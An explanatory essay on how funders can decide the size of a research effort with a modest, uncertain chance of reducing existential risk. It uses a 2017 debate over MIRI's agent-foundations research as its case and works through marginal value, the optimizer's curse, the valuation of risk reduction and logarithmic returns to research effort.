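# How to decide the size of a research effort whose effect on existential risk is uncertain and modest

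## The decision and three answers to it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Research might lower such a risk, but it is often unclear whether a particular line of research will. A funder who gives a problem one chance in ten of mattering for human survival still has to decide whether five, fifty or five thousand people should work on it. This decision arises for any existential risk, from asteroids to artificial intelligence (AI), and people who agree about the chance can disagree enormously about the number of people. A short exchange about AI safety funding in 2017 shows how.

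### The 2017 exchange

In 2017 Daniel Dewey led the work on technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, which recommended grants from Good Ventures, a foundation. That year he published his view of one research programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to argue that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Open Philanthropy had written up a grant to MIRI the year before, with strong reservations about MIRI's research. Dewey had to decide whether to recommend more money so that MIRI could enlarge the programme.

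The programme, which MIRI called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), was an attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete, principled way. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gave the aim as knowing how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. Most of the work was mathematics and philosophy. One topic was logical uncertainty, which concerns how confident a reasoner should be of a mathematical fact that follows from its existing beliefs but would take too long to work out. Another was how an agent should choose when other agents can predict its choice. As Dewey understood MIRI's position, advanced AI was very likely to cause a catastrophe unless somebody made significant progress on many of these problems.

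Dewey was much less convinced. He put the chance that a highly mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, meaning AI that acts as people intend, at about 10%, because he doubted both that the theory would fit real systems and that other research would leave much for it to do. He still wanted enough of the work to continue to produce evidence about whether it would apply to advanced AI, and to give other AI researchers a chance to come across it and become advocates. He wanted people to be reasonably likely to find out if HRAD mattered more than it seemed to. He thought MIRI's current size was "approximately right for this purpose", and as far as he knew, MIRI's own staff didn't think the institute was too small to make steady progress. He was ambivalent about recommending money for expansion.

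A commenter objected to Dewey's judgement that MIRI was about the right size, guessing that his intuition was "relatively inelastic" to MIRI's actual size. The commenter proposed checking whether half or double that size would also have seemed about right. If so, the commenter suggested ignoring MIRI's headcount and asking how many people should work on a topic with a 10% chance of being "instrumental to an existential win". The commenter put the chance higher than 10%, but thought that even 10% would justify "as many as are available". Dewey replied to many of the comments on his write-up but seems not to have replied to this one.

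Dewey was judging the size of one organisation with a possible grant in view, while the commenter was asking how many people anywhere should work on the topic. The commenter also treated the 10% as a stronger claim than Dewey had made. Dewey's figure was the chance that the research would help significantly if it matured. Research can stall before it matures, and help can be significant without deciding whether humanity survives, so somebody who accepts Dewey's 10% should usually put less than 10% on HRAD being instrumental to survival. I doubt this correction would have ended the disagreement, because the commenter might well have given the same answer at 5%.

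### The terms in a small example

Suppose a family at the beach notices an hour before high tide that the car keys are missing. If the keys are in the sand, the tide will wash them away for good. The family thinks there is only a 10% chance that they are there. The probability a person gives to a claim is called their credence. Suppose also that anyone who searches the sand for the whole hour has a 50% chance of finding the keys if they are there, whatever the other searchers do. The family's chance of finding the keys in the sand is then 5% with one searcher, 7.5% with two, and 8.75% with three.

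The marginal value of a searcher is what that person adds, which is 5 percentage points for the first, 2.5 for the second and 1.25 for the third. The average is about 2.9 points, more than twice what the third person adds, so using it would overstate the value of the third person's hour. For research, the natural unit is the researcher-year, meaning one suitable researcher working full time for a year. Its marginal value is the expected benefit of adding one more.

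The third person could instead spend the hour asking at the café where the family had lunch, with, say, a 2% chance of recovering the keys. Those 2 percentage points are the opportunity cost of keeping that person on the beach, which is the expected benefit of the same effort in its best other use. A third searcher on the beach would still help, but would add only 1.25 points, so the third person should go to the café.

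In a counterfactual comparison, we estimate what would change if the effort were a different size. With two people searching the sand, the chance of success is 7.5%. Halving the search to one person would lower that chance by 2.5 percentage points, and doubling it to four would raise it by a little under 2. The family could feel that two searchers was about right without working out either figure, which was roughly the commenter's worry about Dewey.

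### Three rules for choosing a size

Dewey's rule was to support enough people to keep learning whether the work matters. In the beach example, this would mean that before calling everyone over, you send one person to check whether the family had walked across the loose sand. To apply the rule, a funder needs to know what evidence would change the decision, how many people are needed to produce it, and whether it can arrive in time.

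Dewey thought that attempts to explain or fix problems in AI systems using complete axiomatic descriptions were most likely to raise his credence. In reply to a reader, he suggested looking at AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It has to estimate the results of calculations too large to carry out in full, which is a kind of logical uncertainty, so perhaps HRAD could help explain how such systems might fail. A small team could presumably attempt that.

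But a large part of Dewey's credence that HRAD would apply to advanced AI came from the possibility that advanced AI won't look much like today's systems, and he didn't know how to get much evidence about that case. A team that exists mainly to produce evidence would therefore produce the least evidence about the case where its work was most likely to matter. Trials on current systems could still raise his credence if they went well, but bad results would not remove much of the original reason for interest in HRAD.

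The rule also doesn't determine an exact size. If ten people can keep producing evidence, so can twenty, and both sizes will seem about right for that purpose. This makes the commenter's guess plausible, although nobody in the exchange tested it. The rule does set a minimum size, below which the funder would stop learning, but it gives no reason to stay at that minimum if more people would also make the research more likely to succeed.

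The commenter's rule was to employ everyone suitable. A funder needs to know much less to apply this rule, only who is suitable and how many of them it could recruit. The rule is appealing because even a modest chance of helping humanity survive is hard to outweigh when a talented mathematician's alternative is an ordinary job.

The rule is hard to apply when the alternative is another project of the same kind. Dewey thought HRAD less promising than one such project, training AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of. By the commenter's rule, that project should also get everyone available, but nobody can work full time on both. If "available" covered only people who would otherwise do nothing about AI risk, there would be no conflict, but the funder would have to find out what each person would do instead, which the rule seemed to make unnecessary.

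It is also odd that the commenter gave the same answer at a credence of 10% as at some higher one, and named no credence at which it would change. Readers of the write-up disagreed about how useful HRAD might be. In separate notes, Eli guessed that the finished theory would be general enough to give meaningful insight into early advanced AI systems, which is close to the opposite of what Dewey expected. Under the commenter's rule, that disagreement might not affect the size of the effort, but it seems like it should.

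An economist would probably add people until the next one would do more good elsewhere, a rule that neither of them stated. The third searcher followed this rule in going to the café. Of the three rules, it requires the most knowledge to apply. A funder has to estimate the marginal value of another researcher at each size under consideration, and also how much good that researcher would do elsewhere, which varies from person to person. The rest of AI safety may lose nothing when a logician with no interest in machine learning joins MIRI, but it may lose a lot when an experienced machine learning researcher does.

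Dewey did discuss several things that belong in this calculation, without turning them into a number:

- He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding to come from increasing the number of people who know both AI and its risks well. HRAD looked significantly worse for this than other safety research, because few AI researchers had taken an interest in it. This lowers its marginal value relative to the alternatives.
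- Other funders and researchers seemed more likely to neglect HRAD than other alignment work. If it did turn out to matter, support from Open Philanthropy would have made a real counterfactual difference.
- MIRI could expand the programme with money alone, whereas other technical safety work had also taken up a lot of staff time. If staff time was the scarcer resource, a grant for HRAD might displace very little.

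On the last point, another commenter thought funders should aggressively pursue every decent opportunity, because Good Ventures appeared to have abundant wealth and AI safety had few opportunities to fund. If that is right, the opportunity cost of the money was low, and the economist's rule would imply a larger grant than Dewey was inclined to recommend. But the opportunity cost of the researchers' time could still be high, since even a funder with plenty of money can do harm by drawing a scarce researcher away from better work.

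### Why "very neglected" does not give a number

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, publishes profiles of problems it thinks more people should work on. A reader who had skimmed one of these profiles asked how many people should be working on the problem. The reader suspected the answer was "lots more", but couldn't tell whether 80,000 Hours would want the existing 400 to become 500 or 500,000.

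Knowing that a problem is very neglected isn't enough to decide how many people should work on it. "Very neglected" means that few people work on the problem relative to its importance, which at best supports the claim that the next person would do a lot of good. How many more people to add depends on how fast that good shrinks as they join, and on what they would otherwise be doing. For example, two problems with 400 people on each could look equally neglected, even if one came down to a few experiments that another hundred people could finish and the other had room for an entire scientific discipline.

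The reader wrote that returns probably diminish as more people join, and that there is probably no obvious point at which another person stops being useful. That is part of the difficulty, but a funder needs to find an earlier point, where the next person would do more good elsewhere. The third searcher on the beach was still useful there, but would have been more useful at the café.

Suppose that the value of the next person halves whenever the number of people doubles, and that the value of the same person's work elsewhere stays fixed. Under the economist's rule, the effort should then stop growing at 500 people, the reader's lower number, if a person joining the present 400 would do 1.25 times as much good here as elsewhere. It should stop at 500,000 if that person would do 1,250 times as much good here, and "very neglected" could describe either case.

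Choosing the size of the effort requires knowing both the ratio and how quickly the value of adding another person falls as the effort grows. If each doubling in headcount cut that value to a quarter instead of a half, the same 1,250-fold advantage would justify only about 14,000 people.

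## Estimating the chance and the size of the benefit

Before comparing a problem with the alternatives, a funder needs to estimate what the research would achieve if it matured. An overall guess is hard to check, so it helps to estimate three factors separately. The first is the baseline risk, which is the existential risk that would remain if nobody did this research. The second is the share of that risk that success would remove. The third is the probability that the research would help at all, given what everyone else will do about the problem.

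Suppose a problem has a baseline risk of 10%, and the funder thinks the research has a 10% chance of removing a fifth of that risk. Success would lower the risk from 10% to 8%, a gain of 2 percentage points. The expected gain is a tenth of that, which is 0.2 percentage points, or 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

Those 20 basis points are the expected benefit of a mature programme. A team of five might achieve very little of that benefit, depending on how progress grows with effort.

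"A fifth" means a fifth of the existing risk. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) distinguishes this relative reduction from an absolute one, in which 20% would mean 20 percentage points. The two readings differ tenfold when the baseline risk is 10%, and a writer can easily switch between them when using a phrase like "cuts the risk by 1%".

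Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent. Suppose the risk is 20% in the cases where the research would help and a little under 9% in the others. The average is still 10%, but the expected gain is now 40 basis points. Something like this is quite plausible for a backup approach, which helps most when the main approach has failed and the risk is highest. Dependence can also lower an estimate. Thorstad criticises a well-known biosecurity calculation for estimating the number of catastrophes per century separately from the number of future lives at stake, even though a riskier future contains fewer expected lives. The running example keeps the risk at 10% in every case.

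### How Dewey reached 10%

Dewey's 10% was an estimate of the third factor. He gave HRAD roughly a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI systems. Taking into account how few AI researchers advocated it, he put the chance that mature HRAD would significantly help at about 20%, assuming people did relatively little other alignment research. Counting that other research lowered his estimate to about 10%, which he thought was the figure that mattered for the decision.

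Part of Dewey's evidence was that he had found no case in which anyone used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to explain, fix or avoid its problems. The closest work was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker case for HRAD than the one MIRI was making.

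Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied that AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes gave better examples of useful basic theory. Another commenter, Kaj, compared HRAD to temporal logic, which programmers use to state exactly how several processes should share the same data, although it describes only one aspect of the finished program. If such partial descriptions count as precedents, HRAD has better ones than Dewey thought, but they support a weaker claim, since nobody expects temporal logic to make a whole program safe.

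Dewey also had other researchers' opinions. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisors to review five HRAD papers. The reviews left Open Philanthropy with the impression that HRAD had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other technical work, though it called this conclusion "particularly tentative".

Dewey thought misunderstanding could explain only part of the reviewers' lack of interest, even though MIRI works outside academia and writes in an unfamiliar style. The reviewers mostly described the papers accurately, some were impressed by individual results, and several other topics that MIRI had proposed had become popular with AI researchers. But he was also pretty sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, though few philosophers advocated it. So by his own account,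 the relevant experts could fail to appreciate good work from MIRI. He knew a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory and vouched for it, but he knew no comparable experts who vouched for HRAD.

The advisors' opinions were probably his most important piece of evidence on this point. A commenter noticed that all four advisors on the MIRI grant either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. They might share a blind spot, which would make four unfavourable opinions weaker evidence than four independent ones.

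Dewey did not put the chance much lower because MIRI's researchers, whom he considered thoughtful and well informed about AI risk, were far more optimistic than he was. He thought it would be a mistake to give only a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his own. This limits how low the estimate can go, since anyone who put the overall chance at 1% would have to be nearly certain that MIRI was wrong. For example, if he had given MIRI's view a 10% chance of being right, and HRAD had a 60% chance of helping on that view, those cases alone would contribute 6 percentage points.

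The last step in the chain, from 20% to 10%, looks too small at first. Dewey was 75% confident that other research was more promising than HRAD, and he singled out "learning to reason from humans", which means training AI systems on human reasoning. If there is a 75% chance that this approach leaves HRAD nothing to do, simple multiplication gives 20% × 25%, or 5%, rather than 10%.

Multiplying is correct only if the success of the other approach is independent of whether HRAD would apply. The table below compares the probabilities under that assumption with a set that does produce 10%. Both columns use the 20% and the 75%.

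| Case | If independent | To give 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HRAD would help, and other research leaves a gap | 5% | 10% |
| HRAD would help, but other research fills the gap | 15% | 10% |
| HRAD would not help, and other research leaves a gap | 20% | 15% |
| HRAD would not help, and other research fills the gap | 60% | 65% |

In the right-hand column, other research leaves a gap half the time when HRAD would apply, and about 19% of the time when it wouldn't. There is good reason to expect that pattern, because methods designed for today's systems could easily fail if advanced AI looks unlike them. Dewey thought HRAD had its best chance in that case. He also thought some part of HRAD might be necessary to make the other approach reliable.

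Dewey's headings don't show which calculation he had in mind, if any. "More promising" doesn't mean the other approach would leave nothing to do, and HRAD could still help significantly after that approach succeeded. If the factors are independent but HRAD helps in a third of the cases where the other approach works, the result is again 10%. Dewey put a question mark after the 75%, so the arithmetic shouldn't be given too much weight. A funder doing this calculation should still estimate directly how likely other research is to fail if this research is the kind that would work, because assuming independence can halve the result.

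### Had the other approach had enough scrutiny?

Wei Dai, another commenter, objected to the last step. Dewey's optimism about learning to reason from humans relied heavily on the writing of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and technical advisor to Open Philanthropy. Wei Dai estimated that Christiano's approach had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. People at MIRI had apparently looked into it without writing down their criticisms. Christiano's approach may have looked more promising only because fewer people had published reasons to doubt it, and Wei Dai thought it was much too early to count that difference against HRAD.

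Christiano agreed with the basic point, but replied that his proposals were also much more concrete. He was writing code and pseudocode, which people can criticise more usefully than a vague plan. He also expected many of the problems in his approach to appear in MIRI's. Dewey thought the gap in scrutiny was much smaller for the reasons to consider each approach promising, and he found Christiano's reasons easier to follow. Wei Dai suspected they were easier to follow because nobody had yet forced Christiano to complicate them.

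I think Wei Dai had the stronger argument, but the objection can't change Dewey's credence very much. At most, it could remove the discount for other research, which would return the credence from 10% to 20%. If further scrutiny raised the chance of a gap from 50% to 70% in the cases where HRAD would apply, the credence would become 14%. And if critics found a problem that the two approaches share, as Christiano expected, HRAD might look worse as well.

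### Why favoured estimates tend to be too high

Suppose a funder estimates the benefits of ten research programmes and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, that one will probably be too high, because overestimating a programme's benefit makes it more likely to rank first. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

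The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so it is overestimated by at least as much as the truly best option, whose error averages zero. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reproduces this proof and Smith and Winkler's examples. With three equally good options, the funder should expect the chosen one to fall short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations of the error in the estimates, and with ten, by 1.54.

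The problem shrinks as the options' true values differ more, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, they originally gave an expected disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) raised this to 0.54 in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* because of an error in the original simulation.

Errors that affect all the options equally do less damage. Smith and Winkler gave the example of several strategies for one research and development project, all of which depend on the same probability of technical success. If the estimate of that probability is too high, every strategy looks better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the others. The same should be true of a funder comparing 50 researchers with 100 on one problem, since both sizes rely on the same credence. The optimizer's curse is a bigger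 worry when the funder chooses which problem to study or compares the problem with an unrelated use of the money.

A funder can't avoid the optimizer's curse by refusing to write numbers down. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that somebody who informally compares how they feel about several funding opportunities is still choosing the highest of several uncertain impressions.

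The usual remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what you would have expected before seeing the estimate. *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates this with a site that ranked beers. The site added the equivalent of ten average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to each beer's real reviews. Three five-star reviews would bring a beer to only about 4.0, while a hundred would bring it to about 4.9.

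Karnofsky proposed a similar adjustment for charities. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions, the adjusted figure is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the estimate's weight falls quickly as its uncertainty grows.

Here is the calculation for the running example. Suppose that an advocate of the research has a credence of 30%, and so expects 60 basis points. Suppose also that comparable programmes are worth 10 basis points on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and that estimates of this kind have an error with a standard deviation of 30. The variances are 225 and 900, so the prior gets four times the weight of the estimate:

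(4 × 10 + 1 × 60) / 5 = 20 basis points

A credence of 10% would give this same benefit. With a more careful estimate, whose error had a standard deviation of 15, the answer would be 35 basis points. The 10% in the running example is best understood as a credence already adjusted in this way, so there is no need to reduce it again.

Nobody has a list of comparable research programmes with their true values, yet the choice of prior can matter more than anything else in the calculation. David Barry showed this in a comment on Karnofsky's post. Barry took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed it came from the best 5% of charities. A typical charity would then need about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities spanned four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but only $260 if they spanned one. Karnofsky thought people could rarely do the adjustment formally, and preferred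 to state his intuition openly. He also opposed the common practice of multiplying an optimistic estimate by 10% or 20% to be safe, because the right discount depends on how weak the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior.

It isn't obvious that Dewey's 10% should come down, because he wasn't choosing HRAD as his favourite and had already allowed for a good deal of outside opinion. The optimizer's curse gives more reason to doubt the approach he had picked as most promising, learning to reason from humans. Adjusting for the curse would slightly raise his credence in HRAD, for much the same reason that Wei Dai gave.

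### What a basis point is worth

To compare risk reduction with other ways of doing good, a funder also needs to know how much a basis point of it is worth. Some philosophers value it very highly. In 2013 Nick Bostrom considered a future in which Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years. That would be 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each, so he argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. By the same calculation, the 20 basis points in the running example would be worth 20 trillion lives.

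Thorstad thinks that calculations like this go wrong in several ways. First, Bostrom's figure concerns the cumulative risk over all ten million centuries. The risk in each century would have to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of surviving that long. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at 15% to 20% for this century alone. A research programme may well reduce the risk this century, but it is much harder to see how it could reduce the risk in the millionth century.

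Risk in later centuries also reduces the value of surviving this one. If the risk stayed at 10% in every century, a civilisation that got through the present century could expect to last about ten centuries, including this one. At Bostrom's billion lives per century, getting through this century would be worth 10 billion lives, and reducing this century's risk by 20 basis points would be worth 20 million, a million times less than the earlier figure. Greater pessimism about later centuries therefore weakens the case for reducing risk in this one.

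Thorstad applied these two corrections to the biosecurity estimate, which assumed that $250 billion would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. On the most favourable model, saving a year of life had cost as little as 12.5 cents. The cost rose to at least $250 when he assumed a total risk of 20% per century and a reduction in this century only. He put the cost for good global health programmes at about $100.

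His remaining objection is that Earth may never hold as many people as it could support. Fertility has fallen below replacement in most developed countries, and one projection he cites implies that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. 20 basis points of 30 billion lives is 60 million, even assuming no later catastrophe.

The main reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk may be high only for a while. If the risk fell to one in 100,000 per century after this one, the same 20 basis points would be worth 200 billion lives. Thorstad accepts that this would make the value very large again, but he doubts that risk will fall so far and stay there, partly because even a few irresponsible generations could undo the work of the others. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a Rethink Priorities report by Muñoz Morán, generalises the model to cover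 many paths of risk and value. For example, if the risk stayed at 10% but the value of each century grew linearly, the 20 basis points would be worth ten times as much as if value stayed constant.

Another reply is that a research programme can be worthwhile without saving an astronomical number of lives. Thorstad cites an estimate that bed nets can save a life for about $5,000. At that price, saving 20 million lives would cost $100 billion, which would pay for a lot of research. Even someone who gives no weight to future generations has about 8 billion living people to consider. If the catastrophe would come soon enough to kill most of them, reducing its probability by 20 basis points would prevent up to 16 million deaths in expectation.

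The funder can often ignore this dispute. Suppose one programme would reduce AI risk by 20 basis points, and the same people could reduce it by 8 in another. The first is 2.5 times as good whether a basis point is worth a thousand lives or a trillion, because that value cancels out of the comparison. The same reasoning applies to many choices in AI safety, including Dewey's comparison of HRAD with other alignment research.

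The value of the future does not fully cancel out of a comparison between existential risks if the benefits of reducing them last for different lengths of time. Muñoz Morán contrasts a law that the next government might repeal in five years with a space shield that could protect Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. A long future raises the value of the shield much more than the value of the law.

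The value of a basis point matters most when the alternative has nothing to do with existential risk. Suppose a mathematician could add a thousandth of a basis point by doing research for a year, or could save ten lives by taking an ordinary job and donating. If the 10% risk continues in every century, a basis point is worth a million lives, so the year of research is worth a thousand. The effort should then grow until another researcher-year would add only a hundred-thousandth of a basis point, or a hundred-billionth with Bostrom's figure. In practice, Bostrom's figure means employing everyone available, as the commenter on Dewey's write-up proposed. So the commenter's rule makes the most sense for somebody who gives the future an astronomical value and compares research only with ordinary jobs.

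### Is one chance in a million too small?

If 2,000 researchers together secured the 20 basis points, each would contribute an average of a hundredth of a basis point, or a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Some people feel that nobody should base a career on so small a chance. They might compare it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name a number of victims large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

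But in the running example, the research as a whole has a 10% chance of helping and a 1 in 500 chance of making the difference between survival and catastrophe. A single researcher's chance is tiny because 2,000 people share the work, whereas the mugger's is tiny because the claim is absurd. Paying the mugger 2,000 times wouldn't raise the chance to 1 in 500, because if the mugger has no magic powers, every payment is wasted.

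Ignoring very small probabilities would also lead to inconsistent decisions here. Somebody who ignored every chance below one in 100,000 would refuse each of the 2,000 jobs but could, as the funder, approve all of them together. It would be strange if the programme's value depended on whether one person or 2,000 people made the decision. The same problem arises with voting, where each vote is very unlikely to decide the result but a campaign to win 50,000 votes might be sensible.

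It makes more sense to worry about how well the probabilities are supported. Karnofsky applied his formula to a claim whose likely error is as large as the claimed value. If the prior has a mean of zero and X is the claimed value in standard deviations of the prior, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Once X is above 1, larger claims have lower adjusted values.

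Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, replied that this depends on the prior being normal or log-normal, and he thought neither distribution was right for Pascal's mugging. A normal distribution treats extreme values as almost impossible. A prior that gives them more probability wouldn't discount large claims to almost nothing. A normal prior seems hard to defend for existential risk, where the question is whether some actions matter far more than others.

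Dewey's 10% could be wrong by a factor of several in either direction, but he had reviews, conversations and a record of past attempts to support it, and he could say what would change his mind, so I wouldn't call acting on it a mugging. The objection is much stronger against somebody who replaces the 10% with one in a billion and then uses Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives to reach the same conclusion. That result depends almost entirely on the size of the future, and the same calculation could justify almost any research.

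### Research that makes things worse

The research could also increase the risk, whereas the worst outcome considered so far is that it achieves nothing. A large and respected safety programme might make the developers of a dangerous technology overconfident, especially if its researchers are reluctant to criticise their own field. Research can also reveal dangerous information, speed up a technology's development, or fix the small failures that would have served as warnings.

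Muñoz Morán's model allows for this by letting the share of the risk removed be negative. In the running example, the research doesn't help in 90% of cases. If developers wrongly rely on it in a tenth of these, and the risk then rises from 10% to 11%, the expected harm is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 percentage point, or 9 basis points. This reduces the expected benefit from 20 basis points to 11. If developers were misled in a little over a fifth of these cases, the expected benefit would fall to zero.

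In this calculation, the harm comes from research that fails but looks successful. A low credence in success therefore implies both a lower chance of benefit and more cases in which somebody could be falsely reassured. HRAD might be less dangerous than most research in this respect, because developers are unlikely to rely on the theory if nobody can relate it to a real system.

Harms also differ in how they depend on the size of the effort. If a safety programme falsely reassures people just by existing, the tenth researcher adds no further harm, so false reassurance matters mainly when deciding whether to start. If each additional team might publish something dangerous, the harm grows with the effort and should count against every expansion. The running example leaves out both kinds of harm, so its figure of 20 basis points is a little too favourable for any research with a serious chance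 of backfiring.

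## How progress grows with the number of researchers

A funder who expects a mature programme to reduce existential risk by 20 basis points still needs to know how likely the research is to mature with five, fifty or five thousand people. That depends on the returns curve, which relates the effort on a problem to the expected progress. Effort here means cumulative researcher-years, including any that other groups contribute before the catastrophe would happen.

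Most funders have no record of similar problems from which to estimate how progress grows with the number of researchers. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out what they could assume instead.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

In Cotton-Barratt's model, a problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the amount of effort needed to solve it. Any less effort achieves nothing. If the funder knew the difficulty, the returns curve would be a single step. But nobody knows the difficulty, even to the nearest factor of ten, of problems like building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture, an open question about prime numbers.

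Somebody that uncertain has little reason to think a problem is more likely to take 100 to 200 researcher-years than 1,000 to 2,000. So suppose that the difficulty is equally likely to fall in any doubling between a lower limit a and an upper limit b. The chance of success after n researcher-years is then the share of those doublings that n covers:

P(n) = ln(n/a) / ln(b/a)

Going from a = 10 to b = 10,000 takes about ten doublings, so each adds about 10 percentage points to the chance. The chance is 33% after 100 researcher-years, 43% after 200 and 67% after 1,000. Returns are called logarithmic when every doubling of effort adds the same expected benefit.

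After n researcher-years, the next one adds 1/(n ln(b/a)), the slope of the curve. That is about 0.14 percentage points after 100 researcher-years and a tenth as much after 1,000. In the running example, each doubling is worth about 2 of the 20 basis points, and one more researcher-year after the first 100 is worth about 0.03 basis points. This assumes that the difficulty of the research is unrelated to whether it would help.

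As with the searchers on the beach, average progress per researcher-year can overstate what the next researcher-year adds. On this curve, the average is ln(n/a) times the marginal value, which is 2.3 times after 100 researcher-years and 4.6 times after 1,000.

Below a, the formula gives a negative number, and the real chance is zero. The first ten researcher-years achieve nothing by themselves, but all later progress depends on them. A funder who judged the programme by what those ten produced would wrongly conclude that it was worthless. The average return per researcher-year rises until about 27 researcher-years, after which each additional one adds less than the average.

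At b, the chance reaches 100% and further effort adds nothing. Real beliefs don't have such a sharp cutoff, and some problems turn out to be impossible. If there is a 20% chance that no amount of effort would bring the research to maturity, every figure should be multiplied by 0.8, and each doubling adds 8 percentage points instead of 10.

Cotton-Barratt presented the flat distribution as a rough approximation to a smooth, hump-shaped one. In his illustration, it was never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. He suggested using it only if you think no tenfold range has more than about a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty. The example here narrowly fails that test, since each of its three tenfold ranges has a one in three chance, but he meant the 30% to be adjustable. The approximation is much worse if there is a slow method that would certainly work, such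 as checking 100,000 cases one at a time, because much of the probability is then concentrated at the amount of work that method requires.

The value of the next researcher-year also depends on when the funder estimates it. Before any work starts, the researcher-year after the first 100 adds 0.14 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem, partly because there is a one in three chance that the problem will already have been solved. If the first 100 researcher-years have passed without success, the next one adds 1/(n ln(b/n)), or about 0.22 percentage points.

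In this second formula, the chance of success per researcher-year falls until about 3,700 researcher-years of failure and then rises, because the model assumes that a solution will certainly be found by b, here 10,000 researcher-years. In reality, such a long failure should make people suspect that they set b too low. Cotton-Barratt also described an alternative with no upper limit, the Pareto distribution. The next researcher-year then has a chance of α/n, where α is larger for easier kinds of problem, and this chance keeps falling as failures continue.

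### From one problem to a whole field

Most research programmes, even HRAD, cover more than one problem. Cotton-Barratt argued separately that a field with many different problems should also have roughly logarithmic returns, which he called the law of logarithmic returns. A field's actual results should follow this curve, whereas for a single problem only the expected progress does, because the actual result is all or nothing.

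Suppose a field has ten problems that take about one researcher-year each, ten that take about 10, and ten that take about 100, and that the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones. If researchers start with the easiest, they solve ten problems in 10 researcher-years, twenty in 110, and all thirty in 1,110. Each roughly tenfold increase in total effort yields ten more solutions.

This holds only if the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over a wide range and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. It doesn't require researchers to know which problems are easy. One of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet examples had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers divided their effort equally among those still unsolved. When total effort rose from 1,000 units to 2,000, the marginal return fell by a factor of about 1.4, compared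 with 2 for a logarithmic curve. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He suspected that the difference was mostly an artefact of using a fixed list of problems, since real fields usually find new questions as they grow.

The argument also assumes that each solution is useful without the others, which may be false for an existential risk. If an AI system would be safe only after researchers had solved all thirty problems, solving twenty-nine would not reduce the risk. The thirty problems would then amount to one large problem, and the earlier formula for a single problem of unknown difficulty would apply.

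The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed a law of logarithmic returns much earlier, in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He started from the historical record, in which first-rate discoveries seemed to arrive at a steady pace while the resources for science grew exponentially. If resources double every fifteen years, for example, and each fifteen years brings the same number of discoveries, each doubling produces the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt derived the law from theory and found Rescher's work only later.

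One of Cotton-Barratt's examples was drug development, where the number of new drugs approved in the United States had grown roughly linearly despite exponentially growing spending. According to Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years, and then recovered modestly.

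This pattern is what we would expect if easy discoveries were running out, but it has several other possible causes. In *A conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell points out that a new drug has to beat an ever-improving stock of cheap old ones, that regulators have become more cautious, and that companies got used to solving problems by adding money and people. All of these would lower output per dollar even if good ideas for drugs were as easy to find as ever. Cotton-Barratt also acknowledged that easy discoveries running out might not be the whole explanation.

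He also used experience curves, the common pattern in which each doubling of production lowers a product's cost by a fixed percentage. The law of logarithmic returns leads to this pattern if learning effort is proportional to production and each breakthrough cuts costs by a percentage. He thought that, if production grows exponentially, the same reasoning could explain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

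The law fits both drugs and chips only if we count drugs one by one but count progress in chips by doublings. Someone free to choose between the two could fit a logarithmic curve to many histories, which makes the fit a little suspect. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) acknowledge that it can be similarly unclear whether to use a measure of efficiency itself, its logarithm or its exponential. For existential risk, the natural measure is the probability of avoiding the catastrophe, and there is no historical record of that.

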